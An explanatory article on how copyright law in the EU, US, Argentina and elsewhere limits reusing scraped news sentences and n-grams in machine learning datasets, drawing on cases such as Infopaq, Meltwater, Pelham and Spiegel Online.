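# Copyright limits on reusing scraped news sentences in machine learning datasets

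## What copyright protects in a news sentence, and what a dataset does with it

Machine learning systems that handle language learn from large collections of text, which their builders often take from news sites. Copyright covers most of what those sites publish, so many builders share only part of what they collect: runs of a few consecutive words, a few sentences from each article, or the sentences in random order. A cap on the number of words, characters or sentences shared from each article is called a length limit. Builders adopt one because they face two conflicting demands. In *Copyrighted data*, a guide for linguists who work with newspapers, Bednarek (2025) notes that funders and journals encourage or even require researchers to share their data, but a team typically cannot easily pass newspaper articles to anyone outside it.

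Take an invented sentence from a local paper's website:

> The ferry that had outlived two owners and a fire limped out of harbour on Tuesday with nine passengers aboard.

Suppose a builder collects a twenty-word news sentence for a dataset, and a company later trains a language model on that dataset. The law treats six acts in this process separately: crawling the site, storing the page, splitting it into sentences, publishing the dataset, training the model, and producing the model's output. A builder may be allowed to do one of these but not the next.

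### From the news site to the model

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them, makes a copy of the article as soon as it fetches it. The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives authors control over reproduction, which covers any copy, "temporary or permanent", of all or part of a work. The directive exempts some transient copies if they are an essential part of a technological process, have no economic significance of their own, and serve only a lawful use or an intermediary's transmission over a network. An archive that a dataset builder keeps because the text is valuable fits that exemption poorly.

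A dataset builder may store the same sentence several times, in the original web page, a plain-text version and a backup. Deleting the files after training does not undo the copying. American law treats this copying much as EU law does. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, counts downloading, moving files between storage media, converting formats and making filtered subsets as acts that copy a work. Most commenters who addressed the point agreed or did not dispute it.

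Next, a script splits the article into sentences, and the ferry sentence becomes one line in a long file. To get that line, the builder has copied the whole article. A limit of three sentences per article therefore restricts what the builder publishes, but the builder still needs a legal basis for the full copy. Cleaning at this stage may also remove the reporter's name. The Copyright Office warns that this could breach a separate US ban on removing copyright information. The missing name also makes it harder to rely later on the right to quote, which normally requires naming the source and author.

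Posting the dataset for download involves a different right. EU law calls this act "making available", which means putting a work where members of the public can access it from a place and at a time they choose. As worded, the definition covers a dataset that the public can access even if nobody has downloaded it. A research group that keeps the file on its own closed server has reproduced the ferry sentence without making it available to the public. American law has no right by that name, but it gives copyright owners separate rights over distribution and public display.

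A developer who trains a model on the dataset copies it again, first to fast storage and then, in batches, into the machine's working memory. Whether the batch copies count as copies under US copyright law depends partly on how long they last. In *MAI v. Peak*, an appeals court found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to view it or diagnose errors. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, another court found no copy where a buffer held each piece of a programme for no more than 1.2 seconds. The question may matter little in practice, because the developer has usually made longer-lasting copies already.

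Whether a finished model contains copies of its training text is more contested. A language model consists of weights, numbers that training adjusts so that the model's predictions come closer to the training text. The weights mostly capture general patterns, but they can also capture a specific sentence. The Copyright Office cites researchers who tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word more than 90%. Chomsky's sentence is famous, so the test is weak evidence about a line from a local paper. Google and OpenAI argued to the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. But the Office sees a strong argument that copying the weights also copies any text the model can reproduce nearly word for word without finding it in the prompt.

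If someone asks the model about the ferry and the answer repeats the twenty words, that answer is a new copy. A builder's or developer's right to make the earlier copies does not settle whether this one is lawful. Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a law firm's summary of the Copyright Office report, notes that output substantially similar to a training text may also infringe. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advised the EU's Court of Justice on its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, similarly examines the copying before and during training, the trained model, and the chatbot's answer separately.

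### The facts and the reporter's words

A model that answers that a ferry left harbour on Tuesday with nine people aboard repeats little more than facts, which copyright does not cover. Copyright can cover the reporter's expression, such as the verb "limped", the description of a ship that "outlived" its owners, or the mention of the owners and the fire in a single phrase. Whether such a short text is protected depends on whether it is original, which under EU law means that it is the author's own intellectual creation.

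Article 2(8) of the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, the main international copyright treaty, withholds the treaty's protection from "news of the day" and from "miscellaneous facts having the character of mere items of press information". This could be misread as excluding most journalism from the treaty and letting dataset builders take whole articles.

The usual reading of Article 2(8) is far narrower. WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention*, a commentary from the UN agency that administers the treaty, explains that bare news is not protected because it was never a work. Reporters' words are protected as far as they show enough intellectual effort to count as a literary work. On this view, Article 2(8) confirms the ordinary rule that a work needs some intellectual creation, and removes no protection that articles would otherwise have. Courts have to decide,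 text by text, whether a reporter has told the story with some originality or given an "arid and impersonal" account.

Article 10bis of the treaty also supports the guide. It lets countries permit the press to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics, unless the publisher has expressly reserved that use. This permission would have little point if Article 2(8) already left those articles unprotected.

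The broader reading has some historical support. The original treaty text, in KEI's *1886 Berne Convention*, let publishers forbid others to reprint their articles, but the ban could not apply to political discussion or "the reproduction of news of the day". Later versions concern what the treaty protects rather than what others can reprint. KEI's *The Berne Convention revisions for limitations and exceptions to copyright* traces the phrase "mere items of news" to a small edit in 1948. The word "mere" matters because a reporter's own telling of an event is usually more than a mere item.

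Szpunar applied the same division to the press publishers' right, a separate EU right of news publishers over online uses of their publications. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that the right exists to protect investment in a publication and should not give publishers a monopoly over the news. The article in dispute reported a Hungarian singer's wish to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). Any other site may report that wish. But in Szpunar's view, an answer that changes the words can still infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. His opinion does not bind the Court, which has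 yet to rule.

Unfair competition law can protect even bare news. In some places, according to WIPO's guide, it lets a newspaper take legal action against a rival that copies its news instead of paying an agency.

Dataset builders cannot assess fifty million sentences one by one, as a judge could assess the ferry sentence, so they use a length limit as a rough substitute. Kamocki (2021), in *When Size Matters. Legal Perspective(s) on N-grams*, reports that one of the questions language researchers most often ask legal experts is how few words a text must have to be free to use. He says no such number exists. Much depends on the language, the genre, the purpose of the reuse and the team's "risk appetite". Length also does not guarantee originality, since a banal description of a football match may lack it even when it runs to a full paragraph.

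### Three grounds for using the sentence

A builder who wants to publish the ferry sentence can argue that copyright does not protect it, that an exception covers the use, or that the owner has licensed it. The choice also determines what people who download the dataset may do.

A sentence can be unprotected because it lacks originality or because its copyright has expired. Copyright then does not stop anyone, whether a university or a company that later uses the dataset, from publishing the sentence, training on it or repeating it. The dataset builder still needs a legal basis for first copying the whole article, if the article is protected. Expiry helps only with old newspapers, because the Berne Convention sets a general minimum term of the author's life plus fifty years, and countries may set longer ones. Bednarek cites Trove as an example, the Australian national library's database,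 which includes digitised newspapers from before 1955 on the general understanding that they are out of copyright.

An exception permits a particular use of a text under stated conditions, while the text remains protected. The quotation exception, the exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns in text or data) and the American defence of fair use all work this way. The Berne Convention allows countries to create exceptions to the reproduction right, but only for special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests.

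Kamocki discusses two copyright exceptions that could apply to lists of n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words. A research exception may allow a team to compile a list of long n-grams, but the team can then share it only internally and cannot use it commercially. The quotation exception can allow even long passages, provided they appear in an independent work, such as a research paper, whose content justifies them. Neither exception covers posting a free-standing list for anyone to use. The EU's general exception for text and data mining covers "reproductions" of lawfully accessible works, so a dataset builder who is entitled to hold a file may still need another legal ground for posting it.

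A licence is the owner's permission to use a work on set terms. An owner can give up all rights with CC0, a Creative Commons tool made for that purpose, or allow only certain uses. Bednarek calls permission to distribute full articles the ideal solution, but says it may be more feasible to get permission for samples, such as the 2,000-word texts in the ICE collections of English. Small projects often lack the staff to ask every publisher or the money to pay the fees.

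Any permission to reuse a news sentence has to come from whoever holds the rights in the article. Builders sometimes attach an open licence to a finished dataset, but that doesn't clear the sentences inside it. The Berne Convention protects a collection for the creative selection and arrangement of its contents, "without prejudice to the copyright in each of the works" it contains. A builder can therefore license their own creative selection and arrangement, if there is any, but not the rights in someone else's article.

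### Borders and website terms

Copyright is territorial, so each country applies its own law. Under Article 5 of the Berne Convention, each member country gives authors from other member countries the same rights as its own nationals, and they don't have to register or print a notice. The law of the country where an author claims protection determines how far that protection goes. The ferry sentence can therefore be protected in one country but not in another.

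Suppose the newspaper is Irish, the crawler runs in Virginia, the dataset sits on a server in Germany, and a company trains its model in Japan. The crawl then raises a question of American law, the storage one of German law, and the training one of Japanese law. Publication is harder to tie to one country's law, because people almost anywhere can download the file. A copy made lawfully in one country may still infringe in another. Article 16 of the treaty allows a country that protects a work to seize infringing copies even when they come from a country that does not protect it. How far one country's law applies to acts elsewhere remains debatable, and Szpunar devotes a separate part of his opinion to whether EU law can protect against training outside the EU.

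Copyright binds everyone, whether or not they have agreed to it, but a website's terms of use are a matter of contract, so a publisher that relies on them has to show that the dataset builder accepted them. If it can, the terms may forbid more than copyright does, such as collecting sentences too plain to be original. The European Union's directive on copyright leaves contract law untouched, so the copyright and contract questions have to be answered separately.

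Copyright and contract can overlap when the contract is a copyright licence. Kamocki asks whether a builder who shares short extracts against the terms of a licence infringes copyright or only breaks a contract, which has different consequences. The answer may vary by country. He cites a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *IT Development v Free Mobile*, which treated the breach of an intellectual property clause in a software licence as infringement. That case concerned software, so it does not settle the question for a twenty-word extract, which copyright may not protect at all.

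### Limits for legal reasons and limits for engineering reasons

Dataset builders make many cuts for reasons unrelated to law. They filter web text for quality, remove leftovers such as "Read more…" and counts of likes, and delete duplicates. They might drop the ferry sentence because it appeared twice or was too long for the task.

Limits placed on a dataset for legal reasons often make it less useful to its intended users. Bednarek describes options such as replacing some of the words with symbols, publishing sentences in random order, and offering a search page that never shows the full text. Other dataset creators publish only word frequencies, or a description of the articles detailed enough for someone else to collect them again. Linguists can still count words in a corpus of shuffled sentences, but they can no longer study how an article's argument develops. Engineering reasons alone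 probably wouldn't justify that loss.

Some measures serve both legal and technical purposes, so it can be hard to tell why a team adopted them. Removing duplicates improves a training set and may also reduce the amount of text that a model memorises. Kamocki's legal argument for dropping n-grams that occur only once is that if the same words appear independently in several texts, nobody can be certain which one they came from, and an owner who does not recognise an extract will not sue over it. But developers of language models also drop these n-grams because they give a model too little context to learn from. Anyone who borrows a cut-off from an older dataset should therefore find out whether the earlier team chose it on legal advice or only because it worked best in training.

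## The right to quote, from Argentina's thousand-word limit to the European test

Under Article 10 of Argentina's copyright statute, Law 11.723 of 1933 (*Ley Propiedad Intelectual*), anyone may publish comments, criticism or notes on a work for teaching or scientific purposes. They may include up to 1,000 words of a literary or scientific work or eight bars of a musical one, but only the parts of the text that are indispensable for that purpose.

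The thousand-word limit still appears to be in force. WIPO's record of the statute, *Law No. 11.723 of September 30, 1933, on Legal Intellectual Property Regime* (1933), lists the latest amendment as December 2020, when Article 36 was changed and four articles were added after it. More recent decrees deal with other matters. Three decrees of early 2025 changed how authors manage their rights, according to the law firm Beccar Varela's *Reforms in copyright management in Argentina*. A 2024 decree widened the exceptions to the public performance right, and IIPA (2026), a copyright industry group, wants Argentina to repeal the decree.

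The ferry sentence uses only 2% of the thousand-word limit. Many news articles are shorter than the limit, which on its own would let a critic reprint them whole, so for news the other conditions matter more. Marzetti (2012), in *Two Key Laws For The Public Domain Fare Differently In Argentine Congress*, calls 1,000 words an "absolute maximum" and says that the length of the original also counts. He adds that only certain non-profit uses qualify, such as education and research, and that Argentina has no fair use doctrine. The non-profit condition is his reading, since the legal provision itself mentions only teaching and scientific purposes.

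A dataset builder's best argument in Argentina comes from the second paragraph of Article 10, which extends the rule to teaching works, collections, anthologies and the like. A file of news sentences is a collection, and a university could say that it serves science. But since the same rule applies to collections, their compilers presumably still have to show that each extract is indispensable. They may also have to pay, because other people's works form nearly all of a list of news sentences. The third paragraph lets courts set a proportionate payment to the owners when their works form the main part of the new one (*Regimen de Propiedad Intelectual*, 2020).

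Argentine lawyers take a similar view of AI training. Modica Bareiro (2026), in *Entre algoritmos y derechos*, compares the answers that national groups of AIPPI, an international intellectual property association, gave to a 2025 questionnaire. The Argentine group answered that developers need the owner's permission to train on protected works, because no exception covers text and data mining. Modica Bareiro concludes that Latin American exceptions for quotation, teaching and libraries do not cover mass automated uses. These are professional opinions, not court rulings, but the wording of Article 10 gives a dataset builder few arguments against them.

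### Conditions in place of a number

The Berne Convention and the EU's Directive 2001/29 both deal with quotation without counting words. The table compares their conditions with Argentina's.

| Condition | Argentina, Article 10 | Berne Convention, Article 10 | EU directive, Article 5(3)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier publication | Not mentioned | Work already lawfully public | Work already lawfully public |
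| Purpose | Comments, criticism or notes, for teaching or science | No list of purposes | "Such as criticism or review" |
| Extent | Up to 1,000 words, and only indispensable parts | No more than the purpose justifies | No more than the specific purpose requires |
| Fair practice | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Attribution | Not mentioned | Source, and the author if the work names one | Source and author, unless this is impossible |

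The treaty requires its members to allow quotation, while the directive leaves the choice to EU countries. Neither defines fair practice. Under the directive, quotation also must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests. The treaty sets the same limits for exceptions to the reproduction right.

Under Article 10(1) of the treaty, permissible quotations include those from newspaper articles "in the form of press summaries". A press summary lets readers see how newspapers covered an event, and that purpose can justify the extracts. A file of unrelated news sentences looks a little like a press summary and is subject to the same conditions, but it doesn't have that purpose.

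EU countries write their own quotation rules within the limits of the directive. German law, for example, permits quotation to the extent that its particular purpose justifies, including when an author quotes passages in an independent work. But in *Pelham and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that countries cannot add exceptions to those the directive lists. On that reasoning, an EU country could not use Argentina's 1,000-word limit to exempt all shorter extracts, whatever their purpose.

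### The link between a quotation and the text that quotes it

The fullest account of what counts as a quotation in EU law comes from a dispute about two complete texts. Volker Beck, a German politician, wrote a manuscript on criminal policy that appeared in a 1988 book. He repeatedly said that the publisher had altered the manuscript's meaning. In 2013 the news site Spiegel Online published an article disputing this, with links to download both the manuscript and the published version. Beck sued for copyright infringement.

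In *Spiegel Online v Volker Beck* (2019), the CJEU began with the everyday meaning of "quotation". Someone quotes when they use a work, or an extract from it, to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion, or let readers compare the work with their own assertions. They must therefore establish "a direct and close link" between the quoted work and their own reflections, and the quoted work must remain secondary to what they have to say.

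The link between a quotation and the text that uses it is intellectual and need not be physical. The CJEU accepted that a writer can quote by hyperlinking to a separate file, and it repeated an earlier ruling that the quoting text need not be protected by copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *Reflections on the CJEU's judgment in Spiegel Online* infers from the wording that a writer may even quote a whole work. The Court still reminded the German judges that a quotation cannot go further than its purpose requires, because Spiegel Online had made both texts available.

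*Pelham*, decided on the same day, concerned about two seconds of rhythm from a recording by the band Kraftwerk, which another recording reused as a sample. The CJEU held that anyone who relies on the quotation exception must intend to enter into "dialogue" with the work. There can be no dialogue if it is impossible to identify the work. (The Court treated a sample that listeners cannot recognise as a separate matter, which concerns whether there is any reproduction at all.)

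The Berne Convention does not mention the dialogue that the EU test requires, so a dataset builder could object that the test is narrower than the treaty. That objection may have some force for a musician who samples a record, but it is weaker for a list of sentences, because the treaty also permits only "quotations", and people ordinarily quote while saying something of their own.

### A million news sentences released for training

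Suppose a builder takes one sentence from each of a million news articles and posts them in a plain text file for training language models. The ferry sentence is on its own line, between a football score and a weather warning.

The requirement that the work already be lawfully public is the easiest to meet, because the newspaper put the article on its own website. Sentences that exist only in leaked drafts could fail it, because the CJEU requires that the copyright owner or the law authorised the publication.

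The plain file does not meet the attribution requirement, but the builder can fix that by adding columns for the newspaper, the reporter and the web address. These would also let readers identify the article, as *Pelham* requires. The directive excuses a missing name only where giving it is impossible, and a builder who deleted the reporter's name while cleaning the text would struggle to argue that it was.

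Adding a column to the file cannot fix the problem with purpose. The words "such as" leave room for purposes other than criticism and review, including training a model, but the use still has to be a quotation. The builder makes no assertion about the ferry, the article or the reporter's prose for the sentence to illustrate. Nor can the sentence have a direct and close link to the builder's reflections, because the file contains none. The quoted sentences are not secondary to anything either, since the file would be empty without them.

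Under the directive, the permitted length of an extract depends on the purpose of the quotation. Twenty words are a small part of most articles, which looks like the builder's strongest argument, but even twenty words are too many if the builder is not quoting them to make a point.

Fair practice is harder to judge. Few people would stop reading a newspaper because a dataset contains one sentence from each article, and this favours the builder. A publisher could reply that it licenses text to AI developers and that free collections undercut those sales. Even if the builder won this argument, the use would still have to meet all the other conditions.

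Copying therefore does not count as quotation just because it stays within a length limit, since even a short sentence does not qualify on its own. Even if publishing the file counted as quotation, developers who download it would need a separate legal ground for the copies they make during training.

### The same sentence in a research paper

Suppose a linguist writes a paper arguing that local reporters often describe ships as if they were people. The linguist prints the ferry sentence as an example, names the reporter and the newspaper, and points out that "outlived" and "limped" imply that the ship has a lifespan and legs.

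This use meets the European conditions. The article was already public, and the sentence illustrates the linguist's claim about its wording. The sentence is secondary to the argument, and the linguist needs all of it to show how the two verbs work together. Readers can find the source, and nobody will read the paper as a substitute for the local news. The use also fits Argentina's Article 10, because the linguist publishes comments on the text for a scientific purpose and quotes only what the comments need.

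The linguist can quote more than one sentence. Kamocki gives the example of a researcher who quotes a set of sentences from a corpus to illustrate or disprove a hypothesis. A dozen examples that each add something to the argument should be safe. An appendix of 5,000 sentences that the paper never discusses would be much harder to justify, even though each sentence is just as short.

The quotation exception is harder to apply to a finding that rests on all million sentences. The linguist might count how many describe a ship as a person, then link to the full file so that others can check the count. Two points favour the exception: *Spiegel Online* allows a quotation to sit in a separate file, and the sentences are evidence for the linguist's claim. But the linguist discusses the total and not most of the individual sentences, and releasing the file to the public for any use goes well beyond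 what checking the count requires. The judgments did not cover statistical evidence of this kind, so the answer is uncertain, but the linguist would be unwise to rely on the exception for the full file.

### Whether annotation counts as comment

Builders of annotated datasets have a better argument for the right to quote than builders of plain lists. An annotator might read the ferry sentence, label its tone "negative" and mark "limped" as a metaphor. Nobody can understand or check these judgements about the reporter's words without seeing the words. The CJEU does not require the quoting text to be a protected work, so a label's brevity should not disqualify it. In Argentina, the builder could add that annotations are "notes" for a scientific purpose. On this view, an annotated dataset is a long commentary with one comment for each quotation.

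The argument is plausible when the annotations comment on the particular text. Suppose a scholar collects 200 sentences about shipwrecks and writes a paragraph on the imagery in each. Readers come for the analysis and use the sentences to test it. Publishing the same material as a table or data file should not change the result, because each comment would still be linked to the sentence it discusses.

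The argument that annotated sentences are quotations weakens as the annotations become more routine. A program that tags "ferry" as a noun and "limped" as a verb has recorded facts about English grammar. The tags are correct, but the dataset's builder is not using them to defend an opinion or invite a comparison with the article. If the program tags a million sentences overnight, the builder will struggle to show that they intended to enter into dialogue with each article.

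Human labels such as "negative" are closer to comment, but they are hard to reconcile with the requirement that the quoted work be secondary. A developer training a model to detect tone needs both the sentence, as the input, and the label, as the answer the model should learn to give. The label may have cost more to produce, but the sentence serves as training material and does more than support the annotator's opinion.

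Quotation is also less often necessary for a dataset than for scholarship. A scholar writing about the ferry report has to quote it, but a builder who needs examples of negative sentences can often use old newspapers that are out of copyright, openly licensed text, or sentences written for the purpose. This argument is weaker if the dataset is meant to show how today's newspapers write, because that requires recent news. Even then, a general need for recent news does not explain why the builder has to publish a particular sentence from a particular article.

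Annotation could therefore support a quotation defence for a small collection with real commentary, but probably not for a million labelled sentences released for training. A builder whose contribution is the labels could more safely publish them with the web address and position of each sentence, leaving out the sentences themselves. Users would then have to fetch the articles and find their own legal basis for copying them. Some labels would become useless as newspapers edited or deleted their pages.

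## Infopaq and the eleven-word extract

A dataset builder who cannot rely on the right to quote can still argue that the extracts are too short for copyright to protect. The main European ruling on that argument concerned a Danish press clipping service that copied eleven words at a time.

### The clipping service

Infopaq monitored Danish newspapers and emailed its customers summaries of articles on subjects they had chosen. To find the articles, it used a process that the CJEU described in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009):

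1. Employees registered each publication in a database.
2. They cut off the spine and scanned the loose pages, creating an image file of each page.
3. Software converted the images into text and deleted the images.
4. Software searched the text for a customer's search word. For each match, it recorded the page and how far into the text the word appeared, and it copied the word with the five words on either side. It then deleted the full text.
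5. Infopaq printed a cover sheet listing the matches.

One cover sheet recorded a match for TDC, a telecommunications company, 73% of the way through a text: "a forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC which is expected to be bought".

In 2005, an association of Danish newspaper publishers learned of the scanning and objected that its members had not agreed to it. Infopaq asked a Danish court to confirm that it needed no permission, lost, and appealed to the country's Supreme Court, which referred thirteen questions to the CJEU. The two sides agreed that a person could lawfully read the papers, note where a word appeared, and write an independent summary. They also agreed that scanning a page and converting it to text made copies. They disagreed about whether copying eleven words was "reproduction" under Directive 2001/29 and whether the exemption for temporary copies covered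 the process.

### The reasoning on short extracts

The directive does not define reproduction "in part". Austria argued that each country should define it, but the CJEU held that the term needs one meaning across the EU. It reasoned that copyright protects only original texts, and that nothing in EU law treats part of a work differently from the whole. A part is therefore protected if it contains something that expresses the author's intellectual creation.

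Paragraphs 45 to 48 of the judgment apply this to newspapers. Reporters do not create the individual words they use, so copyright does not protect single words. Reporters can be creative only through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words. The CJEU could not rule out that some sentences, "or even certain parts of sentences", show that creativity. Copying eleven consecutive words is therefore reproduction in part if those words express the author's own intellectual creation, and the national court has to decide whether they do.

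The CJEU did not decide whether the words about TDC passed this test. They seem unlikely to pass, since they report a possible sale in ordinary business language.

The number eleven came from the way Infopaq had set up its service, so Kamocki rejects the reading that copying ten words is always allowed. If the software had copied four words on either side of the search term, the Danish court would have asked about nine words, and the CJEU could have given the same answer. The CJEU also did not hold that every eleven-word extract is protected.

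Translation also changes the word count. The eleven Danish words about TDC in Infopaq are fourteen in the English version of the 2009 judgment and thirteen in the English version of a later order in the same case.

The ferry sentence shows why word count is a poor test of originality. The eight-word extract "that had outlived two owners and a fire" contains the reporter's image of the ship as a survivor, while the nine-word extract "out of harbour on Tuesday with nine passengers aboard" gives only facts. A court applying *Infopaq* would have more reason to protect the shorter one.

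### Several extracts from one article

The CJEU also considered the combined effect of the extracts. Infopaq's software copied eleven words each time a search word appeared, and it often looked for several search words. Together, the extracts could reconstruct "lengthy fragments" of an article, which made it more likely that Infopaq was copying something original.

This can happen with only two searches. A search for "owners" in the ferry sentence would return "ferry that had outlived two owners and a fire limped out". A search for "Tuesday" would return everything from "limped" to "aboard", plus the first word of the next sentence. Each extract has eleven words, but together they contain the whole ferry sentence except its opening "The".

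### Temporary copies and the Danish outcome

If the extracts were original, Infopaq needed permission unless the exemption for temporary copies applied. The CJEU held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the technical process requires and the process deletes it automatically. The image and text files could meet that condition, but the printed cover sheet could not because it would exist until somebody chose to destroy it.

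The Danish Supreme Court then asked about the same process without the printout. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the CJEU answered that scanning the pages, converting them to text and storing the eleven words could qualify for the exemption. These copies helped staff write summaries, an activity the law did not restrict. The time they saved was not a separate economic benefit, although a profit from exploiting the temporary copies themselves would have been. The earlier requirement of automatic deletion still applied.

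A dataset builder could make a similar argument for a program that fetches an article, counts how often "ferry" appears and automatically deletes the text. The argument does not work for a published list of extracts, because the builder intends to keep and share the list.

In March 2013 the Danish Supreme Court ruled for the publishers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Denmark*, the court reasoned that Infopaq's process occasionally captured copyrighted text and that the printout ruled out the exemption. The publishers did not have to show that every extract was original. In 2008, before the CJEU's first judgment, Stockholm District Court had ruled for Infopaq in a similar Swedish dispute.

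### Headlines and extracts in the English Meltwater case

English courts soon applied *Infopaq* to an online service. Meltwater crawled newspaper websites and sent its customers a report on each article that mentioned their search term. The report contained a link, the headline, the article's opening words and some words around the search term. The publishers offered services like Meltwater a licence that capped the text at 256 characters, excluding spaces, or roughly fifty English words. The cap did not stop Meltwater from taking several extracts from one article.

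An association of public relations firms argued that its members could receive these reports without a licence of their own. The High Court disagreed in 2010. In *The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited v Meltwater Holding BV* (2011), the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's findings on headlines and extracts.

An executive at the Daily Mail's publisher gave evidence that specialist staff usually write the headlines, that courses teach the skill, and that editors often choose from several options. A headline might include a pun or an emotional hook. The High Court judge found that some of the headlines were literary works in their own right and that the others were part of their articles. A dataset of headlines therefore needs the same care as a dataset of sentences, even though headlines are short and often outside paywalls.

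An Australian court had reached a different result in 2010, finding no copyright in ten selected newspaper headlines, according to E-TIPS's *UK court confirms copyright exists headlines*. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because the Court of Appeal noted that even the Australian court had accepted that a headline could have copyright.

Each side in the English case picked ten search results containing extracts for the judge to examine. She declined to rule on individual examples but had no doubt that many of the extracts, though not all, contained original expression. The public relations association objected that 256 characters were too few to convey more than an article's subject. It also asked how the judge could find that many extracts infringed if she could not decide about any particular one.

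The Court of Appeal answered that the case was about the service as a whole. Meltwater took so many extracts that some would inevitably be original, and its customers were therefore likely to infringe from time to time. (Meltwater also had a dispute with the Associated Press in the United States, which turned on fair use.)

This reasoning is a problem for builders of large datasets. If only one in every 10,000 seven-word sequences in the news were original, a list of fifty million would still contain 5,000 original sequences. However, a list taken from the middle of articles would probably contain a smaller share of original text than Meltwater's reports, which included headlines and opening lines, which journalists write to draw readers in.

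### French and German rulings on short phrases

*Infopaq* leaves national courts to decide whether a particular extract is protected. Kamocki gives examples where those courts have sometimes protected phrases far shorter than eleven words, most of them titles or slogans.

| Phrase | Rough meaning | Country and year | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris Canaille* | Rascally Paris | France, 1956 | Yes |
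| *Bourreau d'enfants* | Tormentor of children | France, 1960 | Yes |
| *Du rififi* | Some trouble | France, 1970 | Yes |
| *Charlie Hebdo* | Name of a satirical weekly | France, 1995 | Yes |
| *À fond la forme* | Full fitness, with a pun on "content" and "form" | France, 2002 | Yes |
| *Un nom pour un oui* | A name for a yes | France, 2011 | Yes |
| *Le permis libre* | The free permit | France, 2016 | No |
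| *Le marketing du désir* | Desire marketing | France, 2017 | No |
| *Ein Himmelbett im Handgepäck* | A canopy bed in hand luggage | Germany, 1964 | Yes |
| *Für das aufregendste Ereignis des Jahres* | For the most exciting event of the year | Germany, 1986 | No |
| *DEA – hier tanken Sie auf* | DEA – fill up here | Germany, 2000 | No |

One German court protected the four-word canopy bed slogan, an odd and memorable image. Another refused to protect a six-word phrase about an exciting event, wording that could appear in almost any advertisement. Kamocki notes that German courts have generally refused to protect slogans and titles in recent rulings. The U.S. Copyright Office also treats names, titles and slogans as too short for copyright.

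The French rulings on titles may matter less to dataset builders than they appear to. French law has a separate provision for original titles, and Kamocki mentions an argument that it only stops others from using the phrase as a title. A list of n-grams does not use the phrase that way. He also discusses a 2008 French ruling on the single word "Paradis", which an artist had placed above the toilet of a mental hospital. The court protected the whole setting as an artistic work, so the ruling does not give anyone control over the word in a text.

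Kamocki thinks two words can be an original literary text in very rare cases. His example is the Polish phrase *krwista krówka*, or "bloody little cow". The two words sound alike, the adjective usually describes a rare steak, and the noun is also the name of a traditional fudge. Few two-word sequences in news reports contain that much wordplay.

### Kamocki's guidance on three, seven and ten words

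Kamocki advises researchers who want to publish a list of n-grams for anyone to use, without relying on a licence or an exception. He considers 3-grams generally free from copyright, and 7-grams a compromise that many may find reasonable, although it carries some risk. He says 10-grams carry a significant risk because only a very liberal reading of *Infopaq* would support publishing them.

He suggests that researchers who publish 7-grams can reduce the risk by removing details that make the source easy to identify, such as proper names, words that occur only once and very unusual sentence structures. This would make the list less useful for studying names or rare words, but that may not matter to someone studying which common words appear together.

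The rulings support the low risk of 3-grams better than they support any particular higher limit. Courts that protected two or three words were usually dealing with titles or slogans written to stand alone, and three words from the middle of a news sentence rarely are. The case for a seven-word limit is weaker, since Kamocki cites no ruling that draws a line there. Both the three-word and seven-word figures also appear in German proposals, but those concern the press publishers' right rather than copyright.

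The guidance is still a sensible way for a small research team to compare risks. A team that does not need longer sequences can choose 3-grams. A team that needs 7-grams should treat them as a risk it has decided to take, and should not tell the dataset's users that copyright does not apply.

### Whether an extract is recognisable

Kamocki also considers a test from *Pelham*, the Kraftwerk sampling case, that does not depend on originality. The Advocate General had advised that even a very small sample is a partial reproduction. The CJEU agreed that a record producer can generally object to a very short sample, but not if the new recording uses it "in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear", according to the University of London's *The use of short extracts from sound recordings in sampling* (2019).

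*The CJEU Pelham decision* (2019) gives two of the CJEU's reasons for not calling an unrecognisable sample a "reproduction". Doing so would stretch the everyday meaning of the word and upset the balance between the producer's rights and the freedom of other artists.

Kamocki applies this test to text when he suggests keeping only n-grams that several authors have used independently. Computers can count sequences across millions of articles but cannot reliably predict whether a court would find each one original.

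He raises two main objections to this test. The first is that it would remove many sequences that copyright does not protect. The Polish phrase *szczęśliwy Zenobiusz*, or "happy Zenobiusz", combines an ordinary adjective with a rare first name. The phrase is not creative, but it does not appear in the National Corpus of Polish, so a builder using that corpus would have to delete it.

The same example shows how hard it is to prove that a sequence is unique. Some people called Zenobiusz must have been happy, and somebody has almost certainly said so, but the phrase is missing from the largest collection of Polish text because even a very large corpus contains only a small part of what people say and write.

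*Pelham* may also be a weak basis for a rule about text. The case concerned record producers' rights, which do not depend on originality, and the CJEU exempted samples that an artist had changed. An n-gram is an exact copy, even though removing the surrounding words may hide its source.

Counting can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping an easily recognised extract. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" appears in many texts because people quote Chomsky. A local reporter's sentence may appear on a hundred websites because a news agency distributed it. Neither example meets Kamocki's condition that different authors used the words independently, but both would appear to meet it on a simple count.

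*Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014), which used 7-grams to find copying between scientific papers, offers a way to reduce this problem. It treated a 7-gram as common only if it appeared in at least four groups of papers that shared no authors with one another. A news dataset builder could similarly group articles by publisher and news agency before counting, although missing bylines and agency credits would cause errors.

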